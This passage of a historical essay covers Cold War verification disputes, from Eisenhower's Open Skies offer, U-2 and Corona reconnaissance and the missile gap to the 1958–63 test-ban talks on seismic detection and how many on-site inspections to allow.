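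The Soviet reply of 27 August was bitter. Moscow said that it had tried to meet the Western powers halfway on a European zone and that they had responded by proposing new zones. It accused American and NATO commanders of wanting the fullest possible information on Soviet industrial and communications centres to prepare an aggressive war. It added that the Arctic alternative could hardly be taken seriously, since flights over barren and thinly populated country would yield no useful information. Two days later the Western powers submitted a working paper whose provisions they declared inseparable, and the subcommittee soon stopped meeting without fixing a date to resume.

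In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons were flying across the Arctic towards its territory. The United States replied by again proposing an inspection zone there. Ten of the eleven members voted for it on 2 May, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Inspection could have addressed the flights Moscow was complaining about, so Soviet officials evidently still thought they would lose more from American cameras than they would gain from warning of an attack.

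### Whether Washington expected a refusal

Many people believed at the time and afterwards that Eisenhower had made the offer knowing the Soviet Union would reject it. Khrushchev came close to saying so in Geneva the day after the speech, when he remarked in front of Eisenhower that people at conferences always made proposals they knew others would turn down, just to win a propaganda advantage. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

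Some of the best evidence for the sceptical view comes from Eisenhower. After he left office, he told an interviewer that he and his advisers had been sure the Soviet Union would not accept the offer, but had thought it a good move. The papers of 1955 deserve more weight, because politicians sometimes claim in retirement to have foreseen what happened.

Those papers also contain support for the sceptics. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 13 October, Dulles said that the offer was less a technical proposal than a means "designed primarily to change the atmosphere of the world". It had put the Russians "on the hook", because they could not easily accept or reject it, and he did not want to let them off. Stassen had suggested a trial in an area one or two hundred miles wide, which he thought might draw Moscow into the whole scheme. Dulles resisted, partly because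 the Soviet side might accept the small plan and so avoid the large one. A negotiator who only wanted to get inspectors into the Soviet Union would probably have sided with Stassen.

But in the same private setting on 28 July, a week after the speech, Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the proposal as if it were a propaganda stunt. He wanted to send Moscow a serious note with further details and to hold off criticising Moscow for at least a month. Eisenhower said that the government should keep pushing the proposal, even if it had to accept some Soviet inspection measures in return. Neither man was speaking to a public audience, which suggests that they meant the offer seriously. SIPRI, which is generally critical of the American position, accepts that fear of a Soviet surprise attack was real at the highest levels of the government and that the offer reflected a genuine wish to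 reduce it. The offers of 1957 are further evidence of this, because a government that wanted only a refusal had no need to spend months persuading its allies to open their territory.

American officials had good reason to make the offer whether or not they expected a refusal. Acceptance would have brought them photographs they badly wanted while revealing little about the United States, which anyone could already photograph from a hired plane. Refusal would have embarrassed Moscow. Niels Bohr had made much the same argument in 1950, when he wrote that a country offering openness would gain from either answer. But Bohr wanted openness to lead to agreement on weapons, and the American record on that point is much weaker.

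The October meeting shows why. Britain had suggested that an international group of scientists look for ways to detect past and present production of nuclear material. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the British to drop the idea because the United States could not share some of what it knew. Dulles added that the United States had been saying it could not agree to ban or reduce nuclear weapons because nobody could detect secret production. If the scientists found a method, he said, "the entire U.S. position would be exposed". Radford said that national security depended on nuclear weapons and would continue to do so indefinitely. These remarks fit Evangelista's argument closely. Eisenhower and Dulles could sincerely want aerial inspection while their government did not want the disarmament that inspection was supposed to make possible. Soviet delegates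 had been alleging much the same thing when they complained of control without disarmament.

Eisenhower was also preparing another way to photograph the Soviet Union. Haight records that in November 1954, eight months before Geneva, Eisenhower had approved money for thirty "special high performance aircraft", the future U-2. If the Soviet government had consented, American crews could have photographed the country lawfully, with a Soviet officer on board. Since it did not, Eisenhower had to decide whether to send them without permission.

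## Overflights, satellites and the missile gap, 1956–1961

Eisenhower approved U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in June 1956. He had said, while the Open Skies offer was still pending, that if Moscow refused it, "we'll fly the U-2". The U-2 was a jet with a range of 2,950 miles and a ceiling of about 72,000 feet, higher than any Soviet fighter could reach. The CIA ran the programme with civilian pilots because Eisenhower thought military aircraft would be too provocative. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the agency's own history of the programme, records that officials assured him Soviet radar might miss the flights, although the agency's scientific office had concluded in May that it would detect them.

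The scientific office was right. The first flight over the Soviet Union photographed the Leningrad shipyards on 4 July 1956, and the second passed over Moscow the next day. On 10 July the Soviet government sent a protest describing much of both routes, and Eisenhower halted the flights. He told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that the American reaction to similar Soviet flights "would be drastic". He worried less about Soviet protests than about Americans learning that their government had violated international law.

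### The bomber gap

At an air show in 1955, observers reported more than 30 Bisons, the new Soviet long-range bombers. They had seen the same ten aircraft several times, because the planes flew past, circled out of sight and came back. Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told senators that Bisons already outnumbered B-52s, the nearest American equivalent. The Air Force put the number of Bisons at almost 100. That summer Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force budget, against Eisenhower's wishes.

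The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. The aircraft could have been elsewhere, but the U-2s had also photographed the Moscow factory that built them, and the CIA cut its estimate of Bison production. The White House then refused Air Force requests for more B-52s to catch up. Four years later, American intelligence estimated in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that the Soviet Union had 135 heavy bombers and tankers and that the number would fall after 1961.

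The CIA circulated its lower figures in November 1956 without explaining where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to cut spending. The people who knew that the new figures came from secret overflight photographs could not tell them so.

### What the U-2 could not cover

Twenty-four U-2 flights crossed the Soviet Union in four years, according to Aviation Week's *CIA Reveals Details*. Each photographed only the cloud-free parts of a strip of ground. Eisenhower decided on every flight himself and refused most requests. He allowed only six flights in the 32 months after October 1957. In December 1958 he asked his intelligence advisers whether the information was worth the added international tension.

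The flights revealed more about how the Soviet Union tested missiles than about where it deployed them. In August 1957 a pilot looking for a test range in Kazakhstan followed the railway lines, because the mission planners did not know exactly where the range was. An analyst later named it Tyuratam after a settlement on a wartime German map. The range had one launch pad in 1957 and still had only one nearly two years later, with two more under construction.

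An operational missile force, unlike a test range, could have been almost anywhere. But the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Americans called the SS-6, was so large that analysts thought it could be deployed only near a railway. Dulles therefore wanted U-2s to follow the main lines, but the few flights Eisenhower allowed could cover only some of them. When these flights found no missiles, analysts could not tell whether there were none or whether the aircraft had flown over the wrong places.

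### Soviet claims and American estimates

Khrushchev said in April 1956 that the Soviet Union would very soon have a missile with a hydrogen warhead that could hit any point in the world. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of such a rocket. The announcement was true, and in October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Later claims went further. By early 1959 Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, was saying that the army was already equipped with intercontinental rockets. That November Khrushchev told journalists, without giving the rockets' range, that a factory he had visited had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

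Eisenhower was unimpressed by Malinovsky's claims. When reporters asked about them, he replied that the Soviets also said they had invented the telephone. Most Americans and many people in the intelligence agencies believed the claims. In February 1959, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. Newspapers and Democratic politicians called this the missile gap.

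American agencies often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a time, the CIA correctly inferred that the engineers had run into problems, while the Air Force assumed the missile was ready. Early in 1960 the Air Force maintained the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles. The Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any, because nobody had found one.

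For the estimate of August 1960, analysts had no count of Soviet missiles. They could not identify a single operational launch site or tell how fast Soviet factories were building missiles. They tried calculating how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answers varied too widely to be useful. In the end they drew up three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency chose the one it thought most likely. The Air Force, which believed that Moscow wanted military superiority, chose the largest. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that his colleagues' dismissal of it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

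The figures below count ICBMs or launchers ready to fire. They come from the August 1960 estimate, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and a September 1961 estimate.

| Agency | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1963 | Estimate in September 1961 for 1961 | Estimate in September 1961 for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | about 50 | about 250 |
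| CIA | 150 | 400 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The analysts knew that their evidence on Soviet missiles was weak. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) explained that the bomber figures came mainly from good information about production and units, while the missile figures depended much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought.

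### The shootdown and the Paris summit

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were to meet in Paris on 16 May 1960. In February, Eisenhower told his intelligence advisers that his great asset at a summit was his reputation for honesty. If the Soviet Union brought down a U-2 during serious talks, he said, it could display the aircraft in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness. He still agreed to more flights, on condition that the last took place no later than 1 May.

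The flights had become more dangerous by then. In March, Air Force experts warned the CIA that the newest Soviet anti-aircraft missile would probably hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. Soviet radar began tracking a U-2 early in its flight on 9 April, but the missile crews reacted too slowly, and Moscow did not protest. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, later said this silence "was virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie".

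The last U-2 flight was to cross the whole Soviet Union from south to north and photograph suspected ICBM sites. Earlier flights had gone no more than halfway across before turning back. Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan on 1 May, and a Soviet missile brought down his aircraft near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals.

Washington announced that a weather research plane had gone missing, a cover story that the CIA had prepared in 1956. James Killian and Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, had argued then that the government should instead admit to a lost flight and say that it was guarding against surprise attack, but nobody followed up their proposal. The CIA had told Eisenhower that no pilot would survive a crash. Khrushchev waited until the Americans had committed to the weather story, then announced that the Soviets had captured Powers alive.

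Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight. In Paris Khrushchev demanded an apology, did not get one and walked out, ending the summit before the leaders could discuss Berlin or a nuclear test ban. Haight suggests that Khrushchev was probably under pressure in the Kremlin. He had known about the flights for nearly four years and had not mentioned them when he visited Eisenhower in September 1959. Staying silent was harder once he had a pilot to put on trial and Eisenhower had publicly defended the flights. Eisenhower sent no more U-2s over the Soviet Union.

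### Corona and the revised estimate

Eisenhower had approved a replacement in 1958, a satellite called Corona that photographed the ground from orbit and dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. The first twelve launches failed. The first success came on 18 August 1960, less than four months after Powers's plane was lost. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Corona*, the satellite covered more than 1,650,000 square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country, and produced more images than all the U-2 flights combined.

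Corona's pictures were much less detailed than the U-2's. The first camera could show nothing smaller than about 35 to 40 feet across, so a large bomber would have been a smudge. A missile base was easier to recognize because its roads, buildings and launch pads were spread over a wide area. Analysts knew what to look for from the U-2's earlier photographs of Tyuratam, since the launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. Corona let them search much more of the country for these sites.

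In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBMs, according to the military writer John D. Gresham. The September estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, reduced this to 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts now had good coverage of more than half the areas where they most expected to find ICBMs. They listed five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected, and found that many suspected areas contained none. Gresham says they also used material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

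Even this range was probably too high. Later accounts based on Soviet sources put the force at a handful of SS-6 launchers, most of them at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The low end of the analysts' range was close to this, assuming only a token salvo from Tyuratam and one operational site, "perhaps Plesetsk". They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for a better missile. The Air Force dissented and kept its estimate of about 50.

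The bluff concerned only missiles that could reach the United States. The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Khrushchev's 250 rockets may have been of this kind, in which case his listeners wrongly assumed they were intercontinental.

### Gilpatric's speech

Senior officials had doubted the missile gap for months. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the new secretary, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters so at an informal meeting. This embarrassed the White House, because President John Kennedy had campaigned on the gap the year before.

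By October 1961 Khrushchev was threatening Western access to Berlin, and the US government wanted people to know how American and Soviet forces compared. On 21 October Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Moscow's boasts, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*. In the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 American heavy bombers and said that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

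Gilpatric did not say in the speech how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how the Americans had counted them. Khrushchev could infer that they had found a way to do so, but the satellite stayed secret. Kennedy read the text beforehand, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, made changes to it. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric says the speech was also meant to persuade NATO allies to build up their conventional forces.

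### What the open society kept secret

The United States used cover stories to hide both the U-2 and Corona. In May 1956 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, announced that the U-2 would study the jet stream and cosmic rays at altitudes up to 55,000 feet, far below its real ceiling. Allen Dulles told only four senior members of Congress about the U-2 project, and they kept it secret for four years. The House Armed Services Committee learned of it only after the Soviet Union shot one of the planes down.

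The story fooled Americans more than it did the Soviet government, whose radar tracked almost every flight. It also helped prolong the belief in a missile gap. When senators questioned Dulles sharply in January 1960, he could not tell them that his figures came from photographs taken over the Soviet Union. Perry (1977) later described a similar problem for treaties in *The Faces of Verification*. A government that wants another to stop a violation must be prepared to reveal what it knows, which may expose its source.

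Corona needed a more elaborate deception, because the press was already speculating about an Air Force reconnaissance satellite. In 1958 the government cancelled part of the Air Force programme and restarted it in secret. It announced a scientific project called Discoverer, which would test spacecraft and carry live animals, and gave officials prepared answers to likely questions. If asked whether Discoverer was a reconnaissance satellite, they were to say "No". The government did not officially acknowledge Corona until 1995.

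Haight writes that this cover hid Corona from the Soviet Union as well as from the public. It may have hidden the details, but Moscow expected the United States to use satellites for intelligence. Perry cites a 1960 article in a Moscow journal that called collecting intelligence by satellite unlawful.

The United States was therefore an open society only in a limited sense, because it could run large secret programmes and lie about them for decades. But these two programmes concealed how it watched other countries, while the size of its own bomber and missile forces remained largely public. It also had to work harder at secrecy than the Soviet government did. American officials had to invent a scientific programme and rehearse answers for reporters, whom Soviet officials could have ignored.

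### Whether secrecy made the Soviet Union safer

Secrecy arguably harmed the Soviet Union. Because Americans could not see how few missiles it had, Khrushchev could claim to have many. His claims encouraged high estimates, which the Air Force and its supporters in Congress used to argue for more American weapons. By the time satellites exposed the bluff, the Soviet Union faced a growing number of American missiles, and it then lost the prestige that Khrushchev's claims had brought.

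The bluff's link to the estimates is well documented, but its link to spending is less certain. Photographs helped Eisenhower resist demands for a large build-up, so the bluff influenced Congress more than him. Kennedy's government expanded its missile programmes even though McNamara and Gilpatric already doubted the gap. By Gilpatric's account, the Air Force first wanted several thousand of the new Minuteman ICBMs and later asked for 2,000. McNamara recommended 1,000. Gilpatric attributed the demands partly to rivalry with the Navy, which was putting its own missiles on submarines. Soviet boasts made such requests easier to defend, but the services would probably have asked for a great deal anyway.

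Soviet secrecy protected a force that could not have survived an attack. The Soviet Union had a few launchers above ground, and American bombers could have destroyed them if their crews had known where to go. Khrushchev's fear of such an attack, which his son later recalled, had some basis. In September 1961, as the American estimate of Soviet missiles fell, Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's staff, outlined a surprise attack by a small force of bombers on Soviet long-range forces, in case the Berlin crisis led to war. The United States never carried out the plan, which depended on the Soviet force being small and the Americans knowing where its bases were.

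The two arguments concern different kinds of concealment. Hiding the launch sites protected the missiles, and Moscow could have hidden them without boasting about how many missiles it had. The boasts may have deterred an attack for a few years, but they also gave Americans a reason to build more weapons and to search harder for Soviet missiles. Silence would not have removed the problem entirely, because analysts in 1960 based their high estimates partly on their own assumptions about Soviet aims, but it would have given the Air Force fewer Soviet claims to quote.

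After the bluff failed, Khrushchev still had plenty of medium-range missiles, but they could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. In 1962 he secretly sent some of them to Cuba. Many historians see this partly as a quick way to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. A U-2 photographed the missiles' launch sites on 14 October.

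## Inspections for a nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Satellites could photograph missile bases but not nuclear explosions deep underground. The three countries argued longest about how many times a year foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to look for hidden tests.

Radioactive fallout had created the public demand for a ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. Other countries could detect explosions in the air by their debris, sound and radio waves. But on 19 September 1957 the United States set off a bomb called Rainier inside a tunnel in Nevada. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT, and no debris escaped. Only seismographs could detect such a test from far away.

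### Why seismographs fell short

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out P-waves, the first seismic waves to reach distant stations. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so at some stations it first moves down. Experts in 1958 accepted no other way of telling the two apart, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty.

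A clear downward first movement at one station was enough to show that an event was an earthquake. Upward first movements at a few stations proved little, because an earthquake might have pushed the ground towards all of them. If the event was small, the constant slight vibration of the ground could hide the first movement. It was especially hard to detect at stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, because a layer in the earth's upper mantle weakens the waves that arrive there. Seismologists also had many small events to sort through, since roughly ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from the Rainier test.

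### The Conference of Experts

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study the problem. Khrushchev first objected that a test ban was a political matter, then agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The Americans sent scientists to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet government assumed that a treaty would follow, and its delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

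Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts and wanted to rely on existing seismographic stations to find underground tests. Western experts estimated that those stations could identify only about 5 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, and half of those equivalent to five kilotons or more. They also distrusted stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which Fedorov said his government would not accept.

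William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. The total matches the 170 to 180 posts given in the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Each land post would have about ten seismographs. Penney expected this system to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and both sides endorsed it. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton tests. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one.

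The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. The Western side wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### Small tests and muffled tests

The experts had only one underground nuclear explosion to extrapolate from. In October 1958 the United States carried out eight more in the Hardtack II series. Two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave useful data. American seismologists concluded that explosions produced weaker signals than they had thought, and that perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes therefore resembled an explosion of a given size. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told Tsarapkin in January 1959 that the Geneva system would meet its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

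The Americans at this time seem to have used the formula *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, where *m* is an explosion's seismic magnitude and *Y* is its yield in kilotons. By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests.

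Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then suggested that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. A blast in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock, but in a large enough cavity the rock only flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner estimated that the likely reduction was closer to ten times.

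When American scientists presented Latter's theory in Geneva in late 1959, Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one. They conceded that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice. Tests with small chemical explosions in cavities soon supported the theory, though the cavities muffled the explosions by a factor of less than 300. Muffling a nuclear bomb was a much larger undertaking. In 1962 the United States planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity.

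The Soviet side also made the weak complaint that the Hardtack seismographs were not the model the experts had specified. Its objection to the data was stronger, because fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two useful explosions could measure magnitude reliably. The Americans had also averaged in stations at distances where signals are always faint, which made the explosions look smaller.

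In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75 and asked for about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the threshold in March, provided that everyone paused smaller tests, but did not name a number of inspections. The Soviet Union had already proposed that inspectors could search 200 square kilometres around the estimated site, and that any event deeper than 60 kilometres would be excluded as an earthquake. Those rules would have failed for Gnome, a bomb the United States exploded about 350 metres down in New Mexico in December 1961. Its depth was estimated from seismic signals at 130 kilometres, and the actual site was outside the area that inspectors could have searched.

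### From twenty inspections to seven

Kennedy's advisers could not agree on how many inspections the United States needed. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, March 2*, John McCloy, the president's disarmament adviser, told them in 1961 that there was "no magic" in the number twenty. Scientists had not been able to tell him the correct number, and Moscow could argue that twenty was as political as its own offer of three. He proposed ten inspections a year, plus one for every five eligible events above fifty, up to a total of twenty. A technical panel expected 70 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, which would have meant fourteen or fifteen inspections if all of them were eligible.

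Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought analysis could narrow the suspicious events to about twenty, so that twenty inspections would cover them all. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought complete coverage was unnecessary. He argued that a single secret test would not change the military balance, and that a country that inspected about a fifth of the events would probably catch a series of tests. Wiesner still preferred to ask for twenty, a number some leaders in Congress considered essential. Kennedy approved the sliding scale, although the commission's staff still opposed any upper limit, according to Gullion's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration*. When the Geneva talks resumed on 21 March 1961, however, the American delegation still asked for twenty, and only later for a range of 12 to 20.

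On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a three-year moratorium and began its largest series of tests, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The American weapons laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable, because the purchase might have suggested that the United States planned to resume testing. The Soviet government could make such purchases without anyone outside the country noticing. In November 1961 it withdrew its offer of three inspections.

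Better data then allowed the United States to ask for fewer inspections. American estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Newer records lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The table gives the number of annual inspections on Soviet territory that each side proposed. The entries for 1960, March 1961 and August 1962 come from Richards and Zavales, and the rest mainly from the State Department's documents for 1961–1963, outlined in its *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

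| Date | Western proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | about 20 | no number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12 to 20, no exact number | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March–April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | inspection still required, no number | 0 |

The Soviet Union renewed its offer in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, who had succeeded Wadsworth, had talked informally with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Kuznetsov apparently believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to agree. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and an aide who was there supported him.

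The two governments tried to settle the matter in ten private meetings in January 1963. The Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations on its territory, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, and later gave noise measurements for three proposed automatic stations. These sealed "black boxes" would record earth movements without foreign staff. The United States wanted at least seven, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The Soviet delegates ended the meetings on 31 January.

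By spring the gap was four inspections a year, but the two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was. An American delegate reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had complained that nobody in Geneva had answered the question "the number of what?" Moscow wanted to fix the number first and expected the details to follow easily. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that they could hardly agree on a number until they had settled most of the details. They suggested a quota covering several years. The letter gave no figure, but a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the quota at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more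 than four a year.

### What three or seven inspections could catch

A simple model shows what the last four inspections were worth. Suppose that seismographs record *N* unidentified events in a year, that *k* of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit *q* events chosen at random and never miss a test. The chance of catching at least one test is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *q*) / C(*N*, *q*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every inspection goes to an earthquake.

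An *N* of 40 is close to what American officials expected. In February 1963, William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told John McCone, the head of the CIA, that he expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year. McCone's notes on the briefing are in the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

| Secret tests among 40 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
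|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | about 34% | about 64% |

A country that tested once would probably not be caught under either quota. One that tested five times would probably be caught under the Western quota of seven inspections, but not under the Soviet quota. This supports Wiesner's argument that inspecting a sample of suspicious events could deter a country from running a series of tests. It gives no particular reason to stop at seven, however, since an eighth inspection would raise the chance of catching a country that tested five times from 64 to 69 per cent.

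In practice, inspectors would not have chosen events at random. Foster thought that intelligence might eliminate as many as half of the suspicious events. If 20 events remained and one was a test, three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 60 and 92 per cent. Good intelligence could therefore improve the odds for three inspections nearly as much as adding four more would. But McCone pointed out that Foster was relying heavily on intercepted communications, and that the Soviet Union could prevent interception by using land lines.

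Inspectors could also miss the traces of a deep explosion, since they would have to search dozens of square miles. If they found them only half the time, the chance of catching a single test with seven inspections would fall from 17.5 to under 9 per cent. The model also leaves out any test too small or too well muffled for seismographs to record. A government planning a secret test could wait until the inspectors had used up their quota for the year. Robert McNamara had suggested in 1961 that inspections should carry over from quiet years to busy ones, and a quota covering several years would have made it harder to count on a period without inspections at the end of each year.

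The formula also omits how much a government would suffer if it were caught and how much inspections would harm the country that admitted them. Soviet leaders objected mainly to the harm from inspections.

### The Soviet objection to inspectors

Soviet negotiators argued that compulsory inspections would gather information unrelated to a test ban, and they called this espionage. They had said the same of Eisenhower's aerial inspection plan in 1955. Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying. In his letter of December 1962, Kennedy told Khrushchev he was not sure he fully understood why inspection was so difficult for the Soviet Union.

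Coe and Vaynman quote a top secret paper, prepared for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, that identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet concern about inspections. Access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so help the United States destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. According to the paper, Soviet leaders also objected fundamentally to any authority on their soil that they did not control and whose purpose was to limit what they could do.

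The paper was apparently written for a meeting in December 1963, after the test ban talks had ended, and its argument about targeting concerned inspection in general. That argument applies better to Open Skies than to a test ban. Seven inspections of 80 square miles each would have covered less than 0.01 percent of the Soviet Union, and American satellites were already photographing much of the rest. But inspectors could have asked to visit places that satellites had shown only in outline, and a Soviet government that admitted seven teams one year might have faced demands to admit more the next.

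The Soviet Union did accept inspection where it had little to hide. In 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect one another's Antarctic stations. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the Soviet Union did not oppose inspection on principle. Its offer of three inspections on its own territory suggests the same. In the spring of 1963, Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he believed this would produce a treaty. He said the American demand for more had made him look foolish.

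### Reports from citizens and scientists

Several American writers hoped that people inside each country could do some of the inspectors' work. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), which included a proposal for "inspection by the people". Under it, a treaty would require everyone to report secret weapons work to an international body. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted governments to appeal publicly to their own citizens, especially scientists, to report violations. In his 1961 story *The Voice of the Dolphins*, he imagined large rewards for doing so. Other versions of the idea offered informants asylum abroad.

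The idea had some practical appeal. A secret test needs miners, drivers, engineers and physicists, any of whom might talk. An informant could also report a muffled test that no seismograph had recorded, or preparations for a future test. And since no foreigner would have to enter the country, the scheme avoided the main Soviet objection to inspectors.

Citizen reporting would have worked much better in the United States. An American who learned of a secret test could tell a newspaper, a member of Congress or a Soviet diplomat, and although he might be punished under the secrecy laws, the story would be public. Wiesner wrote in the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that journals, newspaper columns and the *Congressional Record* already published a great deal of officially secret military information, and that this could not be stopped. A Soviet citizen had no free newspaper, could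 rarely meet a foreigner in private and could not travel abroad without permission. Oleg Penkovsky, the officer who helped the Americans revise their missile estimates, was shot in May 1963. Szilard's public appeal was meant to overcome such fears, but a citizen would have had to trust the promise of the government he was reporting.

The absence of reported violations would therefore have been stronger evidence of compliance in the United States than in the Soviet Union. If, for illustration, each government has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, and someone would report a violation half the time in the United States but only one time in fifty in the Soviet Union, then hearing no report lowers the chance that the United States is cheating to about 5 per cent, while the chance for the Soviet Union stays close to 10 per cent.

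The Soviet tests of 1961 suggest how such a scheme would have fared. Many people must have known that the tests were coming. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected in a note to Khrushchev that July. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues, and Sakharov did not tell the outside world. Americans kept quiet about tests too. In 1993 the Department of Energy disclosed 204 nuclear tests, most of them underground in Nevada, that it had never announced. Those tests broke no treaty, so the people who worked on them had less reason to disclose them, but their silence suggests that the scheme may have relied too much on people speaking out, even in an open society.

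### A treaty without inspectors

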